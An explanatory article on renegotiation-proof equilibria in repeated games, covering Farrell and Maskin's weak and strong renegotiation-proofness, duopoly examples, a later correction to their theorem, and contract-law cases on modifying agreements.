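# Renegotiation-proofness and the limits of binding commitment in game theory

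## Commitment, punishment and the possibility of agreeing to change the plan

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. A commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices that others can see and that still holds when one would prefer to drop it. For example, a lender may commit to seize a house if the borrower stops paying, or two firms may commit to close a joint venture if either of them cheats. Such threats are meant to deter, and if they succeed, nobody has to carry them out. If they fail, the harm has already happened, and carrying out the threat may leave everyone worse off than some other arrangement they could agree on. Economists call a plan renegotiation-proof if the parties will never all want to replace it with such an arrangement. Since the 1980s, they have studied how much cooperation is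 possible when plans must have this property.

The standard example of a commitment is a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops. The enemy sees that he can't retreat and adjusts accordingly. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such tactics in the 1950s. They work only if undoing them is impossible or very expensive, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005). Burning the bridges deals with the general's own temptation to retreat, but it doesn't stop him and the enemy commander from agreeing on a truce that suits them both.

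### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the theory starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists each player's payoff, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose they play once. A player facing a cooperator gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, so both defect and get 0, though both could have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. It is also Pareto-dominated, which means another available outcome is better for every party.

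Repetition changes this, because a player can react in later rounds to what the other did in earlier ones. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player puts on a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 in the next round is worth 1.8 today. A payoff of 2 in every round for ever is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which sums to 2/(1 − δ). Nobody plays for ever, but a constant chance that the game ends after each round has much the same effect as discounting, as Rasmusen (2005) notes in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*. If the players know which round is the last, both will defect in it whatever has happened before. Good behaviour in the round before that therefore earns nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

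When there is no known last round, both players can follow a rule called grim trigger: cooperate as long as both have always cooperated, and defect forever after any defection by either player. A player who keeps to the rule receives 2/(1 − δ). A player who cheats today gets 3 now and 0 in every later round, so keeping to the rule is at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives a general version. If payoffs are rescaled so that cheating a cooperator brings 1 and mutual defection brings 0, and r is the reward for mutual cooperation, the condition becomes r + δ − 1 ≥ 0. Here r = 2/3, so the condition is again δ ≥ 1/3. The players therefore need not be especially patient, provided that each believes the threat.

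Nash equilibrium is a poor test of whether a threat is believable. It requires each player to do well only along the path that play actually takes, so an equilibrium can rely on threats that the threatener would never carry out. Suppose a chain store threatens a ruinous price war against anyone who opens a shop nearby. If every rival believes the threat and stays away, the store never has to carry it out, and the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. Yet if a rival did open, the store would do better to accept the competition. Reinhard Selten's remedy, from 1965, was subgame perfection. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no single player gains by departing from the plan after any history of play, including histories that the plan itself would prevent. The part of such an equilibrium that remains after a given history is now called a continuation equilibrium, as in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*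 (2025).

Grim trigger passes Selten's test because, after a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever. A player who cooperated alone would get −1 instead of 0 and would not change later play.

Many other plans do too, and the folk theorem is a family of results about how many. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved the version that matters most here in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. In a two-player game, if the players are patient enough, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can deliver any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff a hostile opponent could force on them. In the table above that lowest payoff is 0, since a player can always defect. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than 0, and so does an arrangement in which player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects every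 other round, which gives player 1 about 2.5 and player 2 about 0.5 on average. The threat of punishment keeps players from leaving any of these arrangements. Where punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, players do it because they would be punished next if they didn't.

### After the cheating

If one player cheats anyway, by mistake or as a gamble, grim trigger prescribes (0, 0) from then on. With δ = 1/2, returning to mutual cooperation would be worth 4 to each player, while the punishment is worth nothing. If the players can talk, it is hard to see why they would go through with it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, suggested that the victim might propose to overlook the offence and carry on cooperating. In a short companion piece, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), they added that the victim would probably say "just this once".

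A player can foresee being forgiven for cheating. Cheating then yields 3 today instead of 2 and loses nothing later, so the player gains exactly 1 whatever the discount factor. Patience, which made grim trigger work, doesn't help here. Both players can work this out, so neither has any reason to cooperate in the first place.

Ray (2006), in lecture notes also called *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, shows the same thing happening in two rounds. His players have three actions each. One pair of actions gives both players 4, but either could get 5 by deviating. Two other pairs are Nash equilibria of the single round, a good one worth 3 to each player and a bad one worth 1. The players can get 4 in round one by agreeing to play the good equilibrium in round two if both behave and the bad one if somebody doesn't. A player who cheats then gains 1 now and loses 2 later, which deters anyone with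 a discount factor of at least a half. But if the players can talk again before round two, they will settle on 3 each whatever happened earlier. This removes the deterrent, so they can no longer get 4 in round one, and the freedom to renegotiate leaves both worse off.

The idea of equilibrium can't settle whether this objection succeeds. As Ray concedes, individual rationality gives players no way to choose among equilibria for their joint benefit. If two people each expect the worst after a betrayal and act on that expectation, neither is making a mistake. Farrell and Maskin answer by appealing to consistency. Economists who explain cooperation by repetition already assume that players reach a good equilibrium at the outset, presumably by talking it over, and it would be odd if the players lost this ability after the first offence. One could reply that a betrayal reveals something about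 the person who committed it, so the victim may reasonably trust a second promise less than the first. But that reply requires some uncertainty about what the other player is like, and the game above has none.

Farrell and Maskin still consider cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma, because other punishments that the victim has no wish to cancel can sustain it for the same range of δ. But the objection does mean that a threat is not necessarily credible just because it is subgame-perfect.

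### Unilateral revision and renegotiation

"Going back on one's word" can refer to two different failures of commitment. Unilateral revision is one party changing its own later offers or actions without needing anyone's consent, as when a shop that has sworn never to hold a sale holds one. Renegotiation is replacing an agreed plan or contract with another by consent of all the parties to it. A bank and a borrower renegotiate when they replace a repayment schedule that would have bankrupted the borrower with a gentler one that will bring the bank more money. Subgame perfection rules out threats that a party would abandon unilaterally, but it doesn't test whether the parties would agree to renegotiate, so grim trigger can be subgame perfect and still look doubtful.

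Unilateral revision and renegotiation also require different remedies. Giving someone else the right to object is often enough to prevent a unilateral revision. For example, if a shop promises in writing to refund earlier customers the difference when it cuts its price, those customers will hold it to the promise. The same remedy does not prevent renegotiation, because the person with the right to object is one of the people who want the change.

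This is also why an outside enforcer helps less than one might hope. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 2, and a court can tell who did what. Cooperating now brings 2 rather than 1 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so both cooperate even in a single round. The players would not agree to cancel this penalty after a defection, because the victim receives the money and has no wish to waive it. But suppose the contract instead obliges both to shut down a profitable joint business after any defection. Once a defection has occurred, neither wants the shutdown, and because courts enforce private contracts only when a party asks, the business stays open.

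### What the law allows the parties to change

The obvious fix is a clause forbidding later changes. The New York Court of Appeals considered a mild version of such a clause in *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.* (1919). The company had sent Beatty to the Yukon to investigate mining claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business and allowed changes to its terms only in signed writing. He and a partner bought into some neighbouring claims. The company's president and general manager knew and consented, but only orally. When the company later bought those claims, it invoked the writing clause to deny Beatty his share of the profit. Judge Benjamin Cardozo found for Beatty. He wrote that "the clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other," and that no limit two people impose on themselves can destroy their power to contract again. Cardozo had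 another ground for the same result, and two judges dissented, so the decision did not strictly depend on this principle. Courts elsewhere in the United States, and in Australia and Canada, have nonetheless applied it.

A century later, the UK Supreme Court declined to follow Cardozo, though the disagreement is narrower than it looks. *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018) concerned a licence for serviced offices in London that required any variation to be in writing and signed. Rock had fallen more than £12,000 behind on its payments. Its director telephoned an MWB credit controller, who, the trial judge found, agreed to a slower payment schedule. Her boss rejected it, and MWB locked Rock out and sued for the arrears. The Court of Appeal took Cardozo's view and held that the oral deal had also removed the writing requirement. All five Supreme Court judges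 held the variation invalid. Lord Sumption, writing for four of them, saw no reason to stop businesses from binding themselves to a particular form for later changes. Such clauses help prevent disputes about what was said, and they help a company control which of its staff can agree to a change.

Lord Briggs reached the same result by reasoning closer to the theory. He reasoned that a contract binds its parties for as long as at least one of them wants it to, and he thought a private agreement that they could not undo by unanimous consent was "conceptually impossible". He and Lord Sumption disagreed about whether the parties could orally drop a clause requiring changes to be in writing, but nobody doubted that they could drop it in a signed document. MWB's clause was therefore useful protection against a careless telephone call by a junior employee, but it would not have prevented a change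 that both companies wanted.

Courts can also discourage revision by refusing to enforce the new deal. In *Alaska Packers' Ass'n v. Domenico* (1902), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, heard a claim by fishermen who had signed on in San Francisco for $50 or $60 for the season, plus two cents a salmon. The company had invested about $150,000 in a cannery at Pyramid Harbor, a remote spot with a short season. Soon after arriving, the men stopped work and demanded $100. The company could not get replacements there, and after three days the superintendent had new contracts drawn up at that figure, though he told the men he had no authority to do so. Back in San Francisco, the company refused to pay the extra, and the court sided with it. The men had offered only the work they already owed, so the new promise lacked consideration, the legal term for something given in return.

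The trial court had called the new contract beneficial to everyone, and given that the men were idle and the season was opening, it was. But the prospect of such a change can still harm business, even if the change benefits both sides once one of them is under pressure. Few companies would build canneries in Alaska if every crew could reopen its wages on arrival. Economists call this problem hold-up. Sutton, in *Duress by Threatened Breach of Contract*, describes the rule about duties already owed as the common law's traditional means of policing such pressure. The rule also blocks changes that both sides welcome, and American law has since moved towards enforcing modifications made in good faith.

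It is also hard to tell extortion from a fair response to bad news. The fishermen said that the company had given them poor nets. According to Threedy's *A Fish Story* (2001), the trial judge disbelieved them because he thought it obvious that a cannery would want as many fish as possible. It had not occurred to him that there might be too many fish, or that the company was saving money on equipment. Even on the court's own version of events, the original wage held only because the company refused to pay the new one, and if it had paid the $100, the dispute would never have reached a judge.

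How much the possibility of renegotiation weakens commitments in practice is partly an empirical question. Schelling wrote, in a passage that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes, that one can no more deduce what understandings players will reach than prove by logic that a joke is funny. Theorems can establish which commitments survive among players who spot every joint gain and can talk freely, but they are informative about real players only to the extent that those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments can test the assumptions directly by allowing or preventing communication while keeping the payoffs fixed, though the subjects are usually strangers playing for small sums. Loans, public concessions, sovereign debts and treaties involve real stakes, but the parties chose their own terms, often expecting to revise them later, and a threat that works perfectly is never carried out,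 so it leaves little trace in the records. Experiments with AI agents allow the same control as laboratory experiments and far more repetitions, but they are primarily evidence about those agents and bear on people only by analogy.

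## Theorems on repeated games: which punishments survive renegotiation

Both players would rather cancel grim trigger's punishment than carry it out. But if a punishment made the victim of the defection better off, the victim would insist on it. Farrell and Maskin proved which agreements such punishments can support when two players repeat the same game forever and can talk between rounds.

### Weak renegotiation-proofness

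A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) if none of its continuation equilibria strictly Pareto-dominates another. To check this, one works out what each player can expect from then on in every situation that could arise, including those that follow cheating. If both players expect more in situation A than in situation B, the equilibrium is not WRP, because on reaching B they could agree to behave as if they were in A. Grim trigger fails because continued cooperation gives the players (2, 2) and the punishment gives them (0, 0). These are average payoffs per round, calculated as the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor, so a payoff of 2 in every round has an average of 2 for any δ.

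Players can make threats only if later behaviour can depend on earlier behaviour. Subgame perfection allows so much of this dependence that past play can keep two players in a situation they both want to leave. Weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP) is more restrictive, allowing past play to decide between two futures only if the players disagree about which is better.

### Penance in the prisoner's dilemma

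Penance is a punishment in which the offender cooperates for a time while the other player defects. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section plan to cooperate in every round. If player 1 cheats, player 1 must cooperate in the next round while player 2 defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If player 1 refuses, the penance moves to the following round. The same rule applies to player 2.

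Player 1 gains 1 by cheating, since a defector gets 3 instead of 2. In the next round player 1 gets −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3, and later payoffs are unchanged. Player 1 therefore has no incentive to cheat if 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3. The same condition removes the incentive to refuse the penance, since refusing yields 0 instead of −1 now but −1 instead of 2 in the next round. Player 2 has no reason to cooperate during the penance, because defecting yields 3 and cooperating only 2.

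The threshold of 1/3 is the same as for grim trigger. The offender's average payoff over all rounds from the start of the penance is −(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3δ − 1, and the victim's is 3(1 − δ) + 2δ = 3 − δ. At δ = 1/3 the offender's average is 0, the same as under grim trigger, and no punishment in this game can be harsher. With more patient players, penance is milder than grim trigger but still deters defection.

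At δ = 0.5, the penance gives the players payoffs of (0.5, 2.5), while returning immediately to cooperation gives them (2, 2). Player 1 prefers to skip the penance and player 2 doesn't, so neither plan dominates the other. Player 1 can't propose any other plan that both players would prefer to the penance, because (0.5, 2.5) lies on the line segment between (−1, 3) and (2, 2). This segment is part of the game's Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that can't be improved for both players at once.

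In notes from 1983, Farrell conjectured that only constant defection would survive renegotiation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme (1986) disproved this in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showing that if the players are patient enough, any outcome the folk theorem allows in this game has an equilibrium in which the punisher always profits from punishing. A reviewer of the published version (1989) called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". In their reply to van Damme, Farrell and Maskin acknowledged the correction and reported a theorem covering two-player games in general.

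### Theorem 1

Suppose two players want average payoffs of v₁ and v₂, each higher than the level to which a hostile opponent could force that player down. For each player i, look for a pair of actions aⁱ to play when i has cheated. Let cᵢ(aⁱ) be i's cheating payoff, the most that i could get in one round by making the best reply to the other player's part of aⁱ. Let gⱼ(aⁱ) be what the other player, j, gets when both play their parts. Theorem 1 of Farrell and Maskin establishes that (v₁, v₂) is WRP for all δ close enough to 1 if such pairs exist for both players with

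cᵢ(aⁱ) < vᵢ and gⱼ(aⁱ) ≥ vⱼ.

The condition on cᵢ ensures that an offender who resists the punishment still does worse than under the agreement, and the condition on gⱼ ensures that the punisher does at least as well as under it.

Under the plan that supports the agreement, if i cheats, the players use aⁱ for a set number of rounds and then return to the agreement. If i resists the punishment, the count starts again. If j fails to punish i, i's punishment ends and j's begins. The punishment must last long enough to cancel the gain from cheating, but not so long that i would rather resist it forever. When the players are patient, some number of rounds meets both conditions. During the punishment, i gets less than vᵢ and j gets at least vⱼ, so they never both want to cancel it.

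These conditions are also nearly necessary. Any WRP plan that gives (v₁, v₂) has a continuation that is worst for player 1. If there are several, we choose the one player 2 likes best. Player 2 must average at least v₂ in this continuation, because otherwise both players would prefer to restart the plan. Player 2 must also get at least that average in its opening round. Otherwise the later rounds would be better for player 2 than the full continuation and, since the plan is WRP, no better for player 1, so we would have chosen them instead. Finally, player 1 cannot get more than v₁ by cheating in the opening round, because player 1 would then cheat, knowing that no worse continuation could follow. The punisher must therefore do at least as well in the first round of the punishment as under the agreement.

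In the prisoner's dilemma, a punishment in which the offender cooperates and the punisher defects satisfies both conditions for every agreement. An offender who resists gets 0. The punisher gets 3, while a player can average at most 8/3 under any agreement that gives the other player more than 0.

### When punishing is expensive

The prisoner's dilemma is unusual because the harshest punishment for the offender also gives the punisher a high payoff. In most markets, a firm loses money by hurting a rival. In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Farrell and Maskin assume that the price is 2 minus total output and that production costs nothing. The firms' combined profit is then at most 1 per round, which they earn by producing a total of 1. Under the folk theorem, patient firms can divide this profit in any proportion, even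 99 to 1.

To punish firm 1, firm 2 floods the market while firm 1 produces nothing. If firm 2 produces q, it earns q(2 − q), which falls as q rises above 1. If firm 1 resists, it does best by producing (2 − q)/2, which earns it (2 − q)²/4. Suppose the agreement gives firm 1 1/9 of the collusive profit. To keep firm 1 from earning more than 1/9 by resisting, firm 2 must produce 4/3. It then earns 4/3 × 2/3 = 8/9, which equals its share under the agreement. If firm 1's share were smaller, firm 2 would have to produce more and would earn less, but it would need to earn more to match its own larger share. Each firm must therefore get more than 1/9 of the collusive profit.

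The limits tighten if the punishments must also be efficient, meaning that the firms waste no profit even while one punishes the other. Firm 2 can then produce only 1, firm 1 can earn 1/4 by resisting, and each firm must get more than 1/4. An equal split satisfies both sets of limits. In this market, firms can still collude despite the prospect of renegotiation, but not on very lopsided terms. If a firm already takes nearly all the profit, no punishment earns it as much as the agreement does, so it will always be willing to forgive.

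Punishment is harder in a Bertrand duopoly, where firms choose prices instead of quantities and the firm with the lower price serves the whole market. If firm 2 makes a profit at a fixed price, firm 1 can charge slightly less and take almost all of that profit. Firm 2 can therefore earn v₂ while holding firm 1 below v₁ only if v₁ is larger than v₂. By the same reasoning, punishing firm 2 requires v₂ to be larger than v₁, so no profitable agreement survives renegotiation.

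Firm 2 can do better by choosing its price at random, so that firm 1 doesn't know what to undercut. If firm 2 sets the odds so that no price earns firm 1 more than π on average, firm 2 can earn up to π(1 − ln π) while firm 1 sets its price too high to sell anything. With a total profit of 1 to divide, a share of v is safe if v(1 − ln v) > 1 − v, so each firm must get more than about 0.318. This assumes that each firm can later check the other's odds, though Farrell and Maskin remark that they could drop the assumption.

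The result for fixed prices depends on the assumption that firms can undercut by an arbitrarily small amount. Andersson and Wengström (2007), in *A note on renegotiation in repeated Bertrand duopolies*, showed that if prices come in discrete steps, WRP eliminates no relevant subgame-perfect outcome. For example, when two firms split the profit equally, the punisher picks the lowest price, in whole cents, at which it would earn at least half the collusive profit. A rival who undercuts by a cent earns slightly less than half, so both conditions of Theorem 1 hold. But the rival loses so little by being punished that this works only if the firms are extraordinarily patient, so the result gives less reason to expect collusion between actual firms.

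In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, renegotiation destroys all cooperation. The game is a version of stone-scissors-paper that Lloyd Shapley had used for another purpose. The winner of a round gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. In the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, each player chooses each option with probability 1/3 and averages 1/3. By taking turns to win, the players could each average about 1/2.

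To punish player 1, player 2 chooses probabilities for stone, scissors and paper. Player 1 can reply with whatever beats player 2's most likely choice, and so wins with the probability of that choice. Player 2 can never win more often than that, because to win, player 2 must make the one choice that beats player 1's. The offender's cheating payoff is therefore always at least as high as the punisher's payoff. By Theorem 1, v₁ can't be less than v₂, and by the same reasoning v₂ can't be less than v₁, so every continuation must give both players the same payoff. But if one continuation gave each of them 0.5 and another gave each 0.4, they would both abandon the worse one. All continuations must therefore be worth the same, so neither player can be punished, and each again gets 1/3.

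This example is fragile. Evans and Maskin (1989) proved in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that a generic two-player game with finitely many actions has a Pareto-efficient WRP equilibrium if the players are patient enough. "Generic" means that any exception can be removed by some arbitrarily small change in its payoffs, while a game with the property keeps it under all sufficiently small changes. Their proof moves a target along the Pareto frontier, from the point that is worst for player 1 to the point that is worst for player 2. For each target they construct zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and track what each player can guarantee. One player has the advantage at one end of the frontier and the other player has it at the other end, so the advantage is zero at some target in between, where the conditions of Theorem 1 hold at least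 as weak inequalities. The rest of the proof shows that only coincidences among the payoffs could prevent an efficient equilibrium from existing.

The theorem guarantees some efficient agreement, but perhaps not one that the players would think fair. It also puts no limit on how patient they may have to be, and in games very close to Shapley's, they must be extremely patient.

### Strong renegotiation-proofness

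Constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma is also WRP. The players defect whatever has happened, so the plan has only one continuation and there is nothing to compare it with. Yet two players who can talk would surely notice that cooperation backed by penance is available and that both would prefer it. Farrell and Maskin thought WRP too weak to guarantee credibility because it compares a plan's continuations only with each other.

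They therefore proposed a stricter test. A WRP equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) if, whatever has happened so far, no other WRP equilibrium would give both players more than they can expect from carrying on with the plan. Constant defection fails this test, but cooperation backed by penance passes because no feasible outcome is better for both players at any stage. For patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, the SRP payoffs are exactly the efficient ones that give each player more than 0. In the Cournot duopoly, they are the divisions that give each firm more than a quarter of the profit.

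An SRP plan may still include wasteful punishments if no way of escaping them is credible. In an advertising game that Farrell and Maskin describe, a firm earns 3 by advertising heavily while its rival keeps a low profile and earns nothing. The rival can instead respond with a dirty campaign, which earns the rival 2 and costs the heavy advertiser 2. If firm 1 cheats, the plan is for it to advertise heavily for a while and suffer firm 2's dirty campaign. The firms then take turns with the market, with average earnings of 1 for firm 1 and 2 for firm 2. The dirty campaign is wasteful, and other feasible outcomes would be better for both firms. But any such outcome would give firm 2 more than 2, and no WRP equilibrium does that, because firm 2 would then have no worthwhile way to punish firm 1.

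SRP equilibria do not always exist. The Bertrand duopoly has none when δ is close to 1. An inefficient agreement fails because the firms would switch to an efficient one, and an efficient agreement needs random price cuts to deter cheating. Baliga and Evans (2000) explain in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* that a game has no SRP equilibrium if some other WRP equilibrium always dominates such punishments, because each agreement is then ruled out by another that is itself ruled out.

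Schultz (1992), in *A Note on Strongly Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, found general conditions under which no SRP equilibrium exists. He assumed that the one-shot game's Pareto frontier is strictly concave (it bulges outwards with no straight stretches) and contains the frontier of the WRP payoffs, and that some player is always tempted to cheat on actions that lead to this frontier. Strict concavity matters because averaging two different points on the frontier gives a point inside it. To stay on the frontier, the players therefore have to get the same payoffs in every round. This rules out penance, which makes an offender suffer first and recover later.

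Some of these games have no SRP plan, and it is debatable whether this is a fact about the games or a fault in the definition. Farrell and Maskin conceded that SRP is perhaps too demanding. SRP rules out a plan whenever another WRP plan dominates one of its parts, even if players would not believe in that other plan either. Their criticism seems right, so failing to be SRP is weaker evidence against an agreement than failing to be WRP.

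Letting players pay each other removes much of the difficulty. Baliga and Evans allow payments in every round, from incomes more than three times the largest payoff at stake in the game. Patient players then always have an SRP equilibrium. As players become more patient, the set of SRP payoffs approaches the set of all efficient payoffs that leave each player better off than a hostile opponent could force them to be. An offender pays the victim a fine, so the victim wants the punishment to go ahead. Fines alone are not enough, since an offender could refuse to pay and go on cheating, so the players also need a period of hostile play to fall back on. Someone facing a huge fine might still refuse to pay, even when refusing would leave them worse off. Baliga and Evans answer that the terms are hardly unfair to a person who agreed to them and then broke the agreement. That is a reasonable point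 about fairness, but how people respond to such fines is an empirical question.

All these results are for two players. Farrell and Maskin could extend the mathematics to larger groups, but they doubted that the definitions would still be appropriate, because some members of a group might renegotiate without the others.

### A gap in the proof

Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, found a mistake in the proof of Theorem 1. The mistake concerns agreements whose average payoffs no single round can deliver, so the players have to vary what they do over time without ever reaching a point at which both have better prospects than at some other point. Farrell and Maskin combined one of the punishment pairs with a round of randomised play whose payoffs lay beyond the target on the straight line from that pair's payoffs. They assumed without proof that such a round exists.

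The proof can fail when players randomise independently. In Günther's counterexample, the four combinations of actions give payoffs of (0, 0), (2, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 0), and the target is (2.5, 1). With a shared coin, the players could switch between (2, 2) and (4, 0) and avoid (0, 0). If each randomises alone, they will sometimes land on (0, 0), so for some punishments that satisfy the theorem's conditions, they cannot get the payoffs the proof needs. Günther constructed the plan differently and concluded that the original conditions were still sufficient.

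A revised version by Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), published in 2019 as *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, has slightly stricter conditions. The original theorem required g₂(a¹) ≥ v₂ and g₁(a²) ≥ v₁, which allowed both players to earn exactly as much when punishing as under the agreement. As *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* explains, the corrected theorem requires at least one of these inequalities to be strict, so at least one player must earn more as a punisher than under the agreement. The examples above are unaffected, because a punisher in the prisoner's dilemma gets 3 and, for any division strictly inside the duopoly limits, both firms can gain from punishing.

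### Experts and decision-makers

Kuzmics and Steven Kivinen have since applied the theory to advice in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, first posted in 2025. In each round, an expert (an official, say) learns some fact and sends a message about it to a decision-maker (a minister), who has no other source of information and then acts. The two partly disagree about what to do. The message is cheap talk, meaning that it has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. Theorem 1 originally covered games with finitely many actions, and Kivinen and Kuzmics extend it to infinitely many. Their version needs no extra condition for sufficiency, because players in cheap-talk games can reach any feasible average payoff in a single round.

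The best outcome for the decision-maker is to always hear the truth and act on it without regard to the expert's wishes. Subgame perfection allows this if both are patient, because the decision-maker can keep the expert honest by threatening to ignore the expert forever after a single lie. But ignoring the expert hurts the decision-maker too, so both would want to renegotiate. A WRP punishment would have to give the decision-maker at least as much as the agreement does. Since the agreement already gives the maximum, the decision-maker would have to keep believing and acting on every message, and the expert could profit by lying.

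Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that in any WRP equilibrium the decision-maker falls short of this ideal by at least some fixed amount, however patient the two players are. The theorem requires that the decision-maker have a different best action for each possible fact, and that the expert sometimes prefer another of those actions. The proof is simplest if each player can see the other's whole strategy after every round, but the result also holds if they see only the true fact, the message and the action. The true fact must eventually be revealed, because otherwise nobody could tell that the expert had lied.

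The decision-maker can still get honest advice by giving up some control. If the official always wants to spend more than the minister does, the minister can learn the true need and then approve a sum between their two preferences. After a lie, the minister can punish the official by choosing sums that suit the minister better and the official less. In a standard version of the model, the decision-maker's best payoff falls as the expert's preferences move further from the decision-maker's, but it is always higher than the payoff from acting without advice. If the decision-maker could threaten permanent distrust, the best payoff would not depend on the size of the disagreement.

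## Theorems on bargaining over the plan itself: rival accounts of renegotiation

Weak renegotiation-proofness (WRP) does not model how players renegotiate. It compares the payoffs from a plan's continuations and assumes that if both players prefer one of them, they will switch to it. Economists disagree about whether they would, and the answer affects which agreements hold.

### Internal consistency

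In *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games* (1989), B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently arrived at the same definition as Farrell and Maskin. The argument for it starts from the fact that the game looks the same after every round. If the players believe in a plan, they must believe in each of its continuations, so they can't treat a continuation they both prefer as unavailable.

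Bernheim and Ray ruled out random choices of action. Farrell and Maskin allowed them but assumed that each player can later check the probabilities the other used. *Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) gives an example in which this assumption is crucial. If the players see only each other's actions, every efficient WRP equilibrium disappears, and they can only repeat an inefficient one-round equilibrium. A player will randomise only when indifferent between the actions. This may require play to continue differently after each action, and both players may prefer some of these continuations to others.

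Ray gives another example, in which WRP looks inconsistent by its own standard. One pair of actions gives both players 8, two other pairs give (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the rest give nothing. Suppose the players think only two futures are possible, (1, 2) forever or (2, 1) forever. They disagree about which is better, so both futures pass the WRP test. But players who expect (1, 2) from tomorrow on can still get 8 each today, because neither would gain by deviating. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, this raises their average payoffs from (1, 2) to (1.7, 2.6). Expecting (1, 2) tomorrow therefore gives them a reason to play something else today, and they will have the same reason tomorrow.

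### Working back from a last round

This difficulty doesn't arise when the game has a known last round. In that round, the players can only play an equilibrium of the single round, so we keep the equilibria that no other strictly dominates. For the round before, we find what the players can support by promising or threatening the outcomes we kept, and again discard whatever is strictly dominated. We repeat this step back to the first round.

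Ray applies this procedure to a lender and a borrower. Suppose the interest rate is 10% and a borrower who defaults suffers a penalty worth 110. The borrower will then repay a loan of up to 100. The lender chooses which of two projects the loan pays for and is indifferent between them, but the good project earns the borrower 22 more per 100 lent. In the last round, both projects survive the test, because switching from one to the other never benefits the lender. In the round before, the lender can therefore threaten to choose the bad project in the last round if the borrower defaults. This threat raises the borrower's cost of defaulting to 110 + 22 = 132, enough to support a loan of 120.

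Now suppose the bad project can't absorb more than 110. Then only one plan for the last two rounds survives, a loan of 120 followed by one of 100, both for the good project. With three rounds to go, the lender can't credibly threaten to punish a default, because the two would follow this plan even after one. The loan therefore falls back to 100. With four rounds to go it is 120 again, so in a long relationship the loans alternate between 100 and 120, although nobody has defaulted and nothing else has changed. Ray calls these drops "periodic breakdowns" of cooperation.

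Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that as the number of rounds grows, the set of payoffs that survive renegotiation approaches either a single point or a connected part of the efficient frontier. The single point can be inefficient, as with mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Would the replacement last?

In a game with no last round, there is nowhere to start working backwards. Pearce (1987), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria*, argued that a theory of renegotiation for such games has to give history some influence, since otherwise nothing would deter betrayal. Pearce therefore limited the plans to which players can switch, ruling out any plan that they would all want, at some later point, to restart instead of following the rest of it.

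Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma plan to cooperate, and to defect together for one round after any cheating. At δ = 0.5 this punishment is just enough to deter cheating, because a player who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round. The plan isn't WRP, since both players average 1 from the start of the punishment and would get 2 by forgiving. On Pearce's account they would not forgive, because they would be restarting a plan whose next punishment they would also cancel. They could still avoid the punishment by switching to cooperation backed by penance, a plan they would never both want to restart.

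Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1993), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, consider games in which all players have the same options and payoffs, and assume equal bargaining power. A player can credibly object to a harsh continuation if some other self-enforcing agreement never leaves any player with so little, whatever happens. At δ = 0.5, penance gives the offender an average of 0.5, and the offender can object because nobody ever gets less than 1 if the players instead punish cheating by defecting together for one round.

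Nobody can make the same objection to the joint punishment, at least if players don't randomise. A milder plan would always leave both players with more than 1. They could then cooperate in the same round only if each expected more than 2 from the next round on, which is impossible because the game gives them at most 4 in total. If they never cooperate in the same round, they average at most 2 between them, so at least one of them gets 1 or less.

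Penance therefore passes WRP and joint punishment fails it, while the reverse is true of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's test. They show that, under modest assumptions, an agreement passing their test gives all players equal prospects after every history. Equal prospects make sense for players who negotiate as equals, but seem less convincing when one of them has just cheated, because the offender alone can then overturn the penance, even though the victim wants it to go ahead.

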